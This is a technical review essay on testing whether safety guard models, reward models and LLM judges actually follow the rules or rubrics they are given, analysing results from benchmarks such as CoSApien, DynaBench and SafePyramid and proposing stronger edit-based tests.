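The seriousness of the harm doesn't explain the pattern. CSRM labelled all three terrorism answers safe when both rules were present, and it was more permissive about violence than about financial crime. Differences in wording are a more plausible explanation, since a detailed prohibition may outweigh a brief permission. Jiang and colleagues don't state which rule came first in the prompt. If the order was always the same, it could have biased CSRM towards one rule overall, but it couldn't have caused the differences between categories.

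The overall result is some evidence against CSRM relying strongly on common norms. In the contradictory condition, the prohibition and common norms both favour "unsafe" and only the permission favours "safe", yet CSRM answered "safe" in almost three quarters of cases. By the standard used for its training labels, every answer should have been "unsafe", because violating one category was enough even if another listed category allowed the content. However, the training categories weren't written to contradict each other directly, so CSRM's training may never have included a conflict this blunt.

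Counting labels may exaggerate the lean toward permission. For violence, the average reward was −1.38 under the prohibition and +3.62 under the permission. A model that weighted the two rules equally might produce a reward halfway between, +1.12, which would be labelled "safe" because it is above zero. Jiang and colleagues report that the average rewards also lean mildly toward permission, but they omit the values. The zero threshold is also uncertain. In one row of their results, all three terrorism answers are labelled unsafe under the prohibition, but their average reward is +0.17. That average would be negative if "unsafe" always meant a reward below zero.

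### Why permission worked better in one experiment

The permission was much more effective in the contradiction experiment than in the main allow test. Without a competing prohibition, it left about 10 of the 599 answers unsafe (1.7%), compared with 13.5% in the main test. A different mix of the same categories can't explain the difference, because no category in the contradiction experiment had a permission-only rate above 11.1%.

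Other rules in the configuration might explain it, but this is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues don't specify which other rules they kept in either experiment. Perhaps the main test kept the remaining BeaverTails categories and the contradiction experiment used only the target rule. If so, overlapping categories such as "Unethical" could have kept some answers unsafe in the main test, and part of the 13.5% would be correct enforcement rather than bias.

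Under this explanation, the main test should also have had a higher unsafe rate with the strict configuration, because extra prohibitions can only add reasons to label an answer unsafe. Its rate was lower, at 84% against 91%. Both differences would make sense if each rule, whether it forbids or permits, has less influence in a longer list.

Judges show an effect of this kind. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on the same criterion when it is presented alone and when it is in a list. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians, the two verdicts agreed in only 73% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The lowest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CSRM's base model. Random variation contributed little, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least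 98% of the time.

CSRM's training may have reduced this effect, and the two experiments may also have used different answers or differently worded permissions. A researcher could separate the explanations by scoring each answer with the permission alone, with the permission and several unrelated rules, and with the permission and rules that overlap with it. If unrelated rules raised the unsafe rate, the length of the list would be the problem. If only overlapping rules raised it, much of the remaining 13.5% would be defensible.

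### Exceptions with a stated priority

A policy can avoid contradiction by specifying which rule takes precedence. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply such policies. The model reads a conversation and a policy and must list every violated rule. At the basic level, each rule can be judged separately. The next level adds higher-priority exceptions that can waive a basic rule, and conditional rules that impose stricter requirements in some circumstances.

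GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the basic level and 35.3% at the next level. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model that accepts custom policies, fell from 38.6% to 2.0%. The harder policies are also longer, averaging about 29 rules instead of 16. When Zhang and colleagues had the guard model judge one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, it scored 46.5% and 42.3%. It could evidently apply most exceptions once they were matched to the right rules, but couldn't do the matching itself in a long policy.

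For most models, exceptions caused the largest share of errors at the harder level. A common mistake was applying an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. A model that makes this mistake can appear to follow the rule in an allow test, because the permission always applies there. Adding cases in which the permission narrowly fails to apply would reveal the mistake.

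### Reversing the criteria given to a judge

Reversing a criterion goes further than permission, because responses that satisfied the original should violate the reversed version, and vice versa. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed HealthBench criteria after finding that they could often predict a judge's verdict without seeing the response.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general language model, judged responses from four other models, one criterion at a time. Classifiers were then trained to predict its verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Unlike the rule-blind baseline, which hides the rules, this test hides the response. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts, ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Always guessing the same verdict would give 0.50. Classifiers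 also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of non-medical research questions.

This could happen even if the judge's verdicts depend on the responses, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. Most responses will fail a criterion that demands a particular drug at a particular dose, and a classifier can learn to predict that failure from the wording even if every verdict is correct. Bagaria and colleagues designed the reversals to test this explanation.

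The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used another small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of each criterion, and checked the reversed criteria by hand. The judge then scored the same response under the original and the reversed criterion. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

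Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated". For Gemma's responses, the judge's verdict was "violated" under both criteria in 82.4% of cases and "satisfied" under both in 0.8%. For Llama's, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%. Across the original and reversed criteria, about 91% of the verdicts on Gemma's responses were "violated". If the criteria in each pair were exact opposites, half of the correct verdicts would be "violated".

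Faulty reversals could produce this pattern. For example, a criterion might require the response to advise the patient to call an ambulance, and its reversed version might require the response to advise the patient not to call one. A response that never mentions an ambulance violates both, so the judge is right not to change its verdict. A correct reversal would require that the response not advise calling an ambulance. A person checking the reversal could easily approve the faulty version. Bagaria and colleagues don't report how many of their reversals have this problem.

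### The reversed-response control

In another experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it, again with a manual check. The judge gave the right verdict on both responses in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs. It got both wrong in 17.8%, called both satisfied in 21.7% and called both violated in 22.7%.

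In this control, a judge that ignored the clinician's criterion and relied on common norms should still tell most pairs of responses apart, because a response that meets the criterion will usually be better by those norms too. This judge recognised about 59% of the satisfying responses and 60% of the violating ones, when guessing would get 50%. Its failure to react to a reversed criterion may therefore reflect a general tendency to miss deliberate differences between responses, so the reversal results can't be taken as a measure of bias toward common norms.

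The control also makes it unlikely that the earlier results came from a fixed tendency to answer "violated", because the judge's verdicts split almost evenly when the responses were written to satisfy or violate the criterion. The many "violated" verdicts in the other experiment must therefore be related to the responses from Gemma and Llama or to the reversed criteria, which makes faulty reversals more plausible. Mistral-7B may have made similar mistakes when writing the control responses, in which case the 37.7% figure understates how good the judge is.

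The criterion test also counts any change of verdict as correct, because it has no independent label for the original response. In the control, where the intended verdicts were known, about a third of the changes were in the wrong direction. Some changes may be random, since Bagaria and colleagues sampled the models' outputs at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the same prompt produce different answers. Running the judge twice on an unedited criterion would show how often its verdict changes without an edit.

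## Changing only the order or wording of the rules

The edits described so far changed what the rules require, so a model that follows its rules should have changed its verdict. Other edits change only the order or wording of the rules, so the verdict should stay the same. For example, a publisher's policy is the same whether its rule on pork comes before or after its rule on alcohol. If the verdict changes after such an edit, order or wording has influenced it. Flips in a deletion or allow test are then harder to interpret, because the prompt's different appearance may have caused some of them.

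### Shuffling the rules

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 2,000 cases from GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which exactly one rule determines the correct label of each case. They gave four models the rules in original, reverse and random order. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model gave the same verdict under every order. GuardReasoner-3B is a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

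| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

Much of the instability does not show up in accuracy. Qwen3-4B with reasoning gave varying verdicts in 11% of cases, but its accuracy stayed about the same because shuffling the rules corrected about as many errors as it caused. GuardReasoner-3B was the least consistent model, yet its accuracy rose. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell by 7.4 points. If order only added noise, accuracy should be about the same under any order, so the original order must have suited this model. Perhaps the rule that decided the case was often in a position that has more influence on the model's verdicts.

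The large standard deviations of the consistency scores, 31 to 47 points, are not further evidence that verdicts flip arbitrarily, although Li and colleagues cite them as such. Each case is either consistent or not, and the average of a yes-or-no measure determines its standard deviation. An average of 0.796, for example, always gives √(0.796 × 0.204), or about 0.40 (40 points). Repeating the test without shuffling the rules is a more useful check. Qwen3-4B's verdicts hardly vary without shuffling. Its accuracy on 100 GuardSet-X cases was identical in 15 repeat runs at three temperatures, so rule order is the likely cause of its inconsistency.

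Judges that score against rubrics have a similar weakness. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six judges that chose a score from 1 to 5 using a list that described each score. The researchers rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by order would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

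When one prompt contained several criteria, their order also affected the scores. In tests with four candidate responses per prompt, reordering the rubric changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, which would matter a great deal in training. Averaging scores over random orders improved some judges' agreement with human ratings. For those judges, averaging over three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from averaging over ten.

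### The same cases under three rubrics

Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, replaced the whole rubric. Their test set has 520 human-labelled responses, 312 unsafe and 208 safe, in 26 categories of financial risk such as market manipulation and help with money laundering. Each judge scored the set under three rubrics. One follows the style of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and turns on whether the response carries out a specific harmful behaviour. Another follows ShieldGemma and turns on whether the response violates a stated policy. The third, written for finance, covers any direct or indirect help to an attacker. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the measure of robustness is

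cross-rubric range = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

| Judge | HarmBench style | ShieldGemma style | Financial | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 75.00% | 59.62% | 84.23% | 24.61 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.19% | 87.31% | 63.65% | 23.66 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 91.35% | 85.19% | 85.96% | 6.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 92.69% | 92.23% | 94.62% | 2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.96% | 92.23% | 92.31% | 1.35 |
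| Lim and colleagues' 12B judge, fixed rubrics | 93.16% | 91.72% | 92.37% | 1.44 |
| The same, mixed rubrics | 92.84% | 89.84% | 89.24% | 3.60 |
| The same, gradually introduced rubrics | 94.23% | 94.12% | 94.88% | 0.76 |

Judging from its accuracy and recall, Llama-Guard-3-8B wrongly flagged about 22% of the safe responses under the HarmBench-style rubric and about 78% under the ShieldGemma-style one, so an operator who switched between these rubrics would get a very different filter. The rubric that gave Llama-Guard-3-8B its worst result gave GuardReasoner-3B its best, so no rubric was simply harder than the others.

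The small ranges are harder to rank. One case is worth 0.19 points, so a range of 0.76 corresponds to about four cases and a range of 1.44 to seven or eight. The range also compares totals rather than individual verdicts, so a judge could misjudge 30 cases under one rubric and 30 different cases under another and still have a range of zero. Measuring consistency, as in the shuffling test, would reveal this.

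The three rubrics aren't exactly equivalent either. If a response violates a stated policy without helping any attacker, a judge that applies each rubric faithfully should give different verdicts. The human label stays the same, so the test would count one of those verdicts as an error.

### Fixed, mixed and gradually introduced rubrics

The last three rows of the table compare ways of training one model, gemma-3-12b-it. For the "fixed" version, Lim and colleagues used about 28,000 examples with human-curated criteria. For the "mixed" version, they added about 27,000 examples with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for individual cases. The "gradual" version started with two epochs (passes through the training data) on fixed rubrics alone. The share of generated rubrics then rose by ten percentage points per epoch and reached 80% in the tenth.

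Mixing in the generated rubrics from the start raised the range from 1.44 to 3.60 and lowered average accuracy from 92.42% to 90.64%. Introducing them gradually produced a range of 0.76 and an average accuracy of 94.41%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes in the generated rubrics, which they say do less damage once the model has learned a stable standard. That is plausible, but each version was trained only once, and the ranges of the fixed and gradual versions differ by only about four cases.

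It is also unclear what the model learned. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the correct label and had it write each rubric to justify that label. They then discarded any rubric that led another judge to a different verdict. The remaining rubrics therefore all agreed with the label, and no response appeared with a rubric that made the opposite verdict correct. A model could do well on this data while ignoring the rules, as with LPG's training data. CSRM's training labels, by contrast, changed with the configuration.

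The fixed version raises the same doubt. Its training reduced the range from 6.16 to 1.44 without giving the model any practice at applying varied rubrics. The range may have shrunk because the model became better at judging financial risk, or because it learned to disregard the rubric.

### Paraphrase stability

Lim and colleagues also reworded the financial rubric for their gradually trained judge. Accuracy was between 94.81% and 95.00% with the new wordings and 94.88% with the original, a difference of about one case. But one rewording changed the criterion from whether a response disclosed personal information to whether it could cause such information to be disclosed. The new criterion is broader, so it isn't obvious that the results should stay exactly the same.

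In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measure paraphrase stability for rubrics that apply to many different prompts. They generate five paraphrases of each criterion and have DeepSeek-V3 score the same 500 pairs of responses using each paraphrase. They calculate the Spearman correlation between the scores from each pair of paraphrases, then average over the rubric's criteria. The correlation is 1 when two paraphrases produce the same ranking of the response pairs and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

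The averages ranged from 0.365 to 0.702 across nine sets of rubrics, so paraphrasing often changed the ranking considerably. However, greater stability did not mean greater accuracy. Judges using the least stable rubrics, from a method called Auto-Rubric, were the most accurate at predicting which response people preferred (68.7%, against 68.2% with the most stable rubrics). Roy and colleagues warn that agreement does not establish validity. They also exclude rules that should override people's preferences, such as hard safety limits, so their figures may not apply to safety configurations.

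The correlation depends only on rank, so it would still be 1 if a paraphrase lowered every reward by 2. Such a uniform shift is harmless when training compares responses under one wording, but it could change many labels in a guard model with a fixed threshold.

Interpreting the rubric only once can make scores more stable. The method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts a rubric into a fixed checklist, then adjusts the resulting scores to match 200 human-scored examples. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, reordering or paraphrasing the rubric generally affected this method's agreement with human scores less than that of methods that used the rubric's raw text. The human-scored examples may explain part of this, since the method adjusts scores to match the same examples however the rubric is worded.

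### Why stability is not enough

In Lim and colleagues' test, the correct label is the same under all three rubrics. Suppose a judge ignores the rubric and applies a fixed standard that matches 94% of the human labels. Its accuracy is 94% under every rubric, so its range is zero, which is better than that of any judge in the table. If its output is deterministic, it also has 100% consistency in a shuffling test and a paraphrase correlation of 1.

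The missing information has to come from an edit that reverses the correct verdict:

| | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit reverses the correct verdict** | The model follows the rules, or its verdicts are unstable | The model ignores or misreads the rules |
| **Edit preserves the meaning** | The model reacts to wording, order or chance | The model follows the rules, or ignores them |

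A model that follows its rules changes its verdict in the top row and keeps it in the bottom row. A model that ignores its rules keeps its verdict in both rows, and one with unstable verdicts changes it in both, so a good result in one row alone doesn't show that a model follows its rules.

DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B with reasoning had similar consistency under shuffling, at 86.7% and 89.1%. But when Li and colleagues deleted the violated rules, DynaGuard-8B changed only 36% of its verdicts, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning changed 82%. The two tests used different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but consistency alone would have suggested that the models followed their rules about equally well. The judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested kept its verdict in most cases even when they reversed the criterion, and in a paraphrase test this consistency would have looked like a strength.

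The edits in both rows must be made to the rules. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should change the verdict with edits that shouldn't, but it applies them to the responses. A judge could therefore ignore the rubric and still pass by applying common norms, as in the reversed-response control that Bagaria and colleagues ran.

### Both tests on the same judges

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) covers both rows for judges that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions. For the bottom row, a model rewrote the policy by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators then compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk counts as a violation. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six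 points unchanged, and 97% passed at the first attempt.

They also reran each unedited prompt three times to measure how often verdicts change by chance:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewriting − flip rate between identical runs.

The correction matters even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most randomness. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict between identical runs 6.8% of the time. Rewriting the policy changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, depending on the type of edit, so the average excess was only 1.1%. Some other judges were more sensitive to the edits. Moving exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier-scale model in the study, had no excess.

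For the top row, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 516 changes across five judges, 515 were from unsafe to safe, as they should have been, so none of these judges was ignoring its policy.

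In Weng and colleagues' figures, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did for every judge, even without subtracting chance flips. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The judges mostly distinguished the two kinds of edit, though all except GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.4-mini were also clearly sensitive to wording.

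A change in the right direction can still be wrong for a particular case. A judge that labelled every case safe under the lenient policy would never change a verdict in the wrong direction. One of the datasets, ASSEBench, has separate human labels for strict and lenient standards, and Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that these labels differ in half of the cases. If the 200 cases in the policy-switching test had the same mix, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141, which would be too many, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64, which would be too few. Comparing each verdict with the human label for the same standard would test this directly.

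## Benchmarks built on policies not seen in training

An operator who adopts a guard model usually replaces its whole list of rules, often with rules written after the model was trained. Tests that edit a single rule can't show how well a model applies 30 unfamiliar rules, many of them irrelevant to the conversation. Several benchmarks therefore supply complete policies that the model hasn't seen in training and compare its verdicts with labels.

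Errors on these benchmarks are hard to explain. Suppose a model is given a policy of 20 rules and flags a response that the benchmark labels compliant. The model may have applied common norms instead of the policy, misread a rule, missed an exception or lost track of a long prompt, or the label itself may be wrong. In a deletion test, comparing the verdicts before and after the deletion narrows down the cause. A benchmark that pairs each conversation with only one policy doesn't allow this comparison.

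### CoSApien and DynaBench

Jingyu Zhang and colleagues introduced CoSApien in 2024. It has 200 prompts, 40 for each of five policies, including those of the game developer, the film producer and the Arab book publisher described earlier. Some of the policies' rules are more permissive than common norms. For example, the public prosecutor's policy allows discussion of "methods or approaches for criminal or violent actions", which many models would treat as dangerous. Other rules are stricter than common norms. The book publisher's policy rules out stories in which grandchildren visit their grandparents in a senior community, because older people in the region usually live with their families.

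Jiang and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with little safety training, to generate one response to each prompt for the reward model to score. Mistral complies with many requests that a more cautious model would refuse, so its responses contain more violations to detect. Jiang and colleagues don't describe how they decided which responses violated the policy.

DynaBench, which Li and colleagues used in their deletion tests, has a separate policy for each conversation. One of its rules is "Thank the customer when signing off". Each label is a single verdict on the whole conversation, and a violation can be in any of the chatbot's turns.

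CSRM scores only the last response in a conversation and accepts at most 8,192 tokens, too few for some DynaBench policies. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to select the 20 rules most relevant to each conversation. They then had CSRM score each chatbot turn separately and counted the conversation as unsafe if any turn was flagged. The rule that mattered was among the top ten search results in more than 90% of cases, so the top 20 rarely omitted it.

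### CSRM's scores

The table gives F1 scores from Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.869 | 0.382 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.859 | 0.664 |
| DynaGuard-8B with reasoning | 0.782 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| CSRM | 0.946 | 0.758 |

On CoSApien, CSRM's lead is too large to be due to chance, even with the small sample. For a model that correctly flags 100 violations, an F1 of 0.946 means about 11 errors and an F1 of 0.814 means about 46. On DynaBench, CSRM is only 0.024 ahead of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the other models' DynaBench scores were also copied from Hoover and colleagues' paper, so not every model was tested with the same procedure.

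F1 depends on the threshold a model uses to separate safe from unsafe responses. For training, a reward model's ranking of responses matters more, and on CoSApien the gap in ranking is much smaller. One measure of ranking is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every violation scores worse than every acceptable response. It was 0.987 for CSRM and 0.973 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's lower F1 probably came mostly from flagging too many responses as unsafe, which Jiang and colleagues observed in instruction-following models generally.

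In the SafePyramid paper, Zhang and colleagues object that DynaBench rules such as "Never use emojis" test general instruction following more than safety policy enforcement. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's good score. Common norms don't cover the use of emojis, just as they don't cover discounts.

DynaBench is still useful despite this objection. Llama Guard 3, which looks mainly for the harms it learned in training, almost certainly caught fewer than one in ten violations on DynaBench. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model uses the policy it is given, but not that the model will accept content that violates common norms.

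### What a model can score without the rules

Llama Guard 3 scored much higher on CoSApien, at 0.840, although Jiang and colleagues found that it responds little to changes in the configuration. To interpret such a score, a researcher needs the rule-blind baseline, which can be far above chance.

Even a program that reads nothing can get a high F1. If a share p of the cases are violations, a program that flags every case has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

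F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Flagging every response gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the cases are violations, and 0.84 when 72% are. Llama Guard 3 also scored 0.84 on CoSApien, though Jiang and colleagues don't report the share of violations. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.953, so it did more than flag everything. If a model that largely disregards the configuration can rank the responses this well, CoSApien's policies probably agree with common norms in most cases.

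*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personal preferences, has a high baseline even though its designers tried to keep it low. It contains 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. An existing dataset supplied criteria for what each user wanted from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and a reward model had to pick the one that met them. Guessing would be right half the time.

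Ma and colleagues ran their main test without information about the user. Most of the general models and reward models still chose correctly in 60% to 75% of cases. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 72% to 76%, depending on the subject. With the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. In a related check, a judge that saw the criteria agreed with human ratings on the better answer in 97.5% of pairs. An accuracy of 80% on this benchmark would therefore be weak for a model given the criteria. It is 30 points above chance but only about 4 points above Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on its best subject without them.

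Ma and colleagues attribute the high baseline to a partial overlap between personal criteria and what people generally prefer. Their human ratings support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers that met the criteria averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness, and answers that avoided them averaged 4.30 to 4.55. A reward model can therefore pick the right answer fairly often by choosing the more helpful one. The pairs also differ in helpfulness, then, although Ma and colleagues claim they differ "exclusively" in how well they suit the user. However, the raters could see the criteria, so they may have marked an answer as less helpful because it missed what the user wanted.

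When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell below the baseline. It recovered, and often exceeded the baseline, when they trained another model to turn those questions into explicit criteria. A score below the baseline suggests that the extra text is distracting the model.

### Principles about quality instead of safety

RABench tests reward models on unseen policies outside safety. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a response. They used 150 to train their reward model, RewardAnything, and kept 50 for the benchmark. One principle favours clear, concise language without jargon, and another favours detailed responses with examples.

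Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow a principle. Four strong models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm searched for the longest ranking that most of the four supported. Two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses.

RewardAnything, which has 8 billion parameters, ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything from Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.3%. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced the labels, which probably helped its score. RewardAnything may have had a similar advantage, because its training rankings came from much the same procedure as the labels.

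Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version of RewardAnything without any principles. It scored 67.4%, so it achieved more than half of the full model's margin over chance. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a conventional reward model with one fixed standard, scored 71.4%, about the same as Qwen3-8B with the principle in its prompt.

This is probably because models wrote every response to follow the principle, and a stronger model tends to write a response that is better both by the principle and by ordinary standards. Few of the principles require anything that people would normally dislike. A harder benchmark would include each pair of responses twice, under two principles that favour opposite responses, so a reward model that ignored the principle would score 50%.

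This version of the baseline differs from Ma and colleagues'. Retraining without the rules shows how predictable the labels are from the responses alone. Hiding the rules from a finished model shows how much that model depends on them, though it may also perform worse simply because the prompt is incomplete. Researchers who can run both tests should report both results.

### SafePyramid's three levels

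SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, makes it much harder to score well without seeing the rules. A model that hasn't seen the policy can't know which rule numbers to list as violated. The correct list has between five and seven rules on average, and an exact match requires the whole list to be right.

The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, named L0, L1 and L2. One language model wrote the conversations and three others wrote the policies, one level each. For each policy, the three models that hadn't written it voted on which rules the chatbot had violated. Domain experts reviewed a random sample and agreed with more than 90% of the results.

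In one conversation, a user at a start-up in an imaginary country wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot helps but repeatedly advises the user to see a lawyer.

At L0, the basic level, the policy has 17 independent rules. The chatbot violates Rule 17, which forbids outlining steps for collecting sensitive voice data automatically without asking users. About half of the rules at this level are distractors, which concern the same subject but forbid something the chatbot didn't do.

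L1 keeps these rules and adds 13 that interact with them. One is an exception that waives rule 17 if the user mentions children's data and the chatbot acknowledges the risk. The chatbot must then provide the steps and a way to verify parental consent. It gave the steps but no way to verify consent, so the correct list now contains the exception instead of rule 17. Another new rule applies because the user wants to use recordings from a friend's home device. The chatbot must now tell the user to delete the recordings as well as recommend legal review.

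The exception conflicts with common norms, since most people would want stricter rules when children are involved. A model that followed those norms might keep rule 17 on its list. Zhang and colleagues don't separate cases like this from cases where the policy and common norms agree.

L2 expresses the policy in invented concepts, so knowledge of real laws and safety categories helps little. In the example, the chatbot is subject to an "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol". A conversation enters "Lapsed Standing" once the chatbot has provided "Deployment-Ready Material" and the user has disclosed that the company isn't properly registered. After that, the chatbot may not provide any more of this material. The policy defines each of these terms, and a model can't apply the rules without the definitions.

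### Exact-match scores

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules. In the lower half, the models judged one rule at a time, and a program combined the verdicts into a list.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy at once** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
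| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| **One rule at a time** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Judging one rule at a time helped the guard models most. At L1 it raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's score above what GPT-5.5 scored when judging the whole policy at once. It also helped GPT-5.5 at L1 but slightly reduced its scores at L0 and L2. DynaGuard-8B did badly even at L0, despite an F1 of 0.731 on DynaBench. Telling whether a conversation breaks any rule is evidently much easier than identifying every rule it breaks.

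These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. Additional checking helped, mainly at L1. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 900 cases inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model work through a task in several steps. Its exact-match rate rose from 33.3% to 41.1% at L1 and from 19.4% to 20.4% at L2.

Exact match is a strict measure, and it gets stricter as policies get longer. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent. It would then get all 16 rules of a typical L0 policy right 52% of the time (0.96¹⁶), and all 29 rules of a typical L1 policy right 31% of the time. Both figures are close to GPT-5.5's scores, so the added rules alone could explain its entire decline between these levels.

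At L2, with 33 rules, an accuracy of 96% per rule would give a score of 26%. GPT-5.5 scored 12.9%, which corresponds to about 94% per rule. Zhang and colleagues also measured wrongly listed and missing rules, and their results imply that GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 mistakes per case at L0, 1.0 at L1 and 2.5 at L2. L2 was clearly harder for GPT-5.5, but by both measures the model still judged most rules correctly. The same calculation gives about 1.1, 4.5 and 7.0 mistakes for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, so longer rule lists alone can't explain its decline.

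Wrong labels also limit exact-match scores. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match all 33 labels in about 72% of cases. Some labels are debatable. In the start-up conversation, the user says that a boss has claimed a legal exemption, and an L1 rule requires the chatbot to warn that such claims need independent legal verification. The chatbot replied that "Authority claims like that need verification" and recommended consulting a professional, but the official label is that the rule was violated. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well people do, so it isn't clear how close to 100% a careful reader would get.

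### Reliance on norms or harder reading

L2 policies are harder to read, and most of the available evidence favours this explanation for the low scores at that level. The scores are also consistent with reliance on common norms, because a model that usually depends on familiar ideas of privacy or fraud would struggle when a policy replaced them with invented ones.

L2 differs from L1 in more than wording. Its policies are longer, averaging 4,300 tokens with the conversation instead of 2,800, and have about ten conditional rules instead of seven. The checklist for validating them is also inconsistent. One item requires each rule to keep "the EXACT logical meaning" of its conventional counterpart, while another requires the rules to have different conditions and different logic from those at L0 and L1. In the start-up example, the logic is clearly different. The vocabulary, the length and the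 rules themselves therefore all change between L1 and L2.

GPT-5.5's typical mistake at L2 also has little to do with norms. When a conditional rule applies, the correct list includes the rule it makes stricter, not the conditional rule itself. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed conditional rules at a rate of 2% per case at L1 and 26% at L2, although the conditional rules used the same template at both levels. Common norms give no reason to confuse the two kinds of rule, so this looks like a failure to keep track of a complicated text.

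More reasoning helped most on the hardest text. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a more lenient score that gives credit for nearly correct lists. Higher effort added 14.5 points at L2, 5.5 at L1 and little at L0. This fits the reading explanation, but a model might also need extra reasoning to set aside its own norms.

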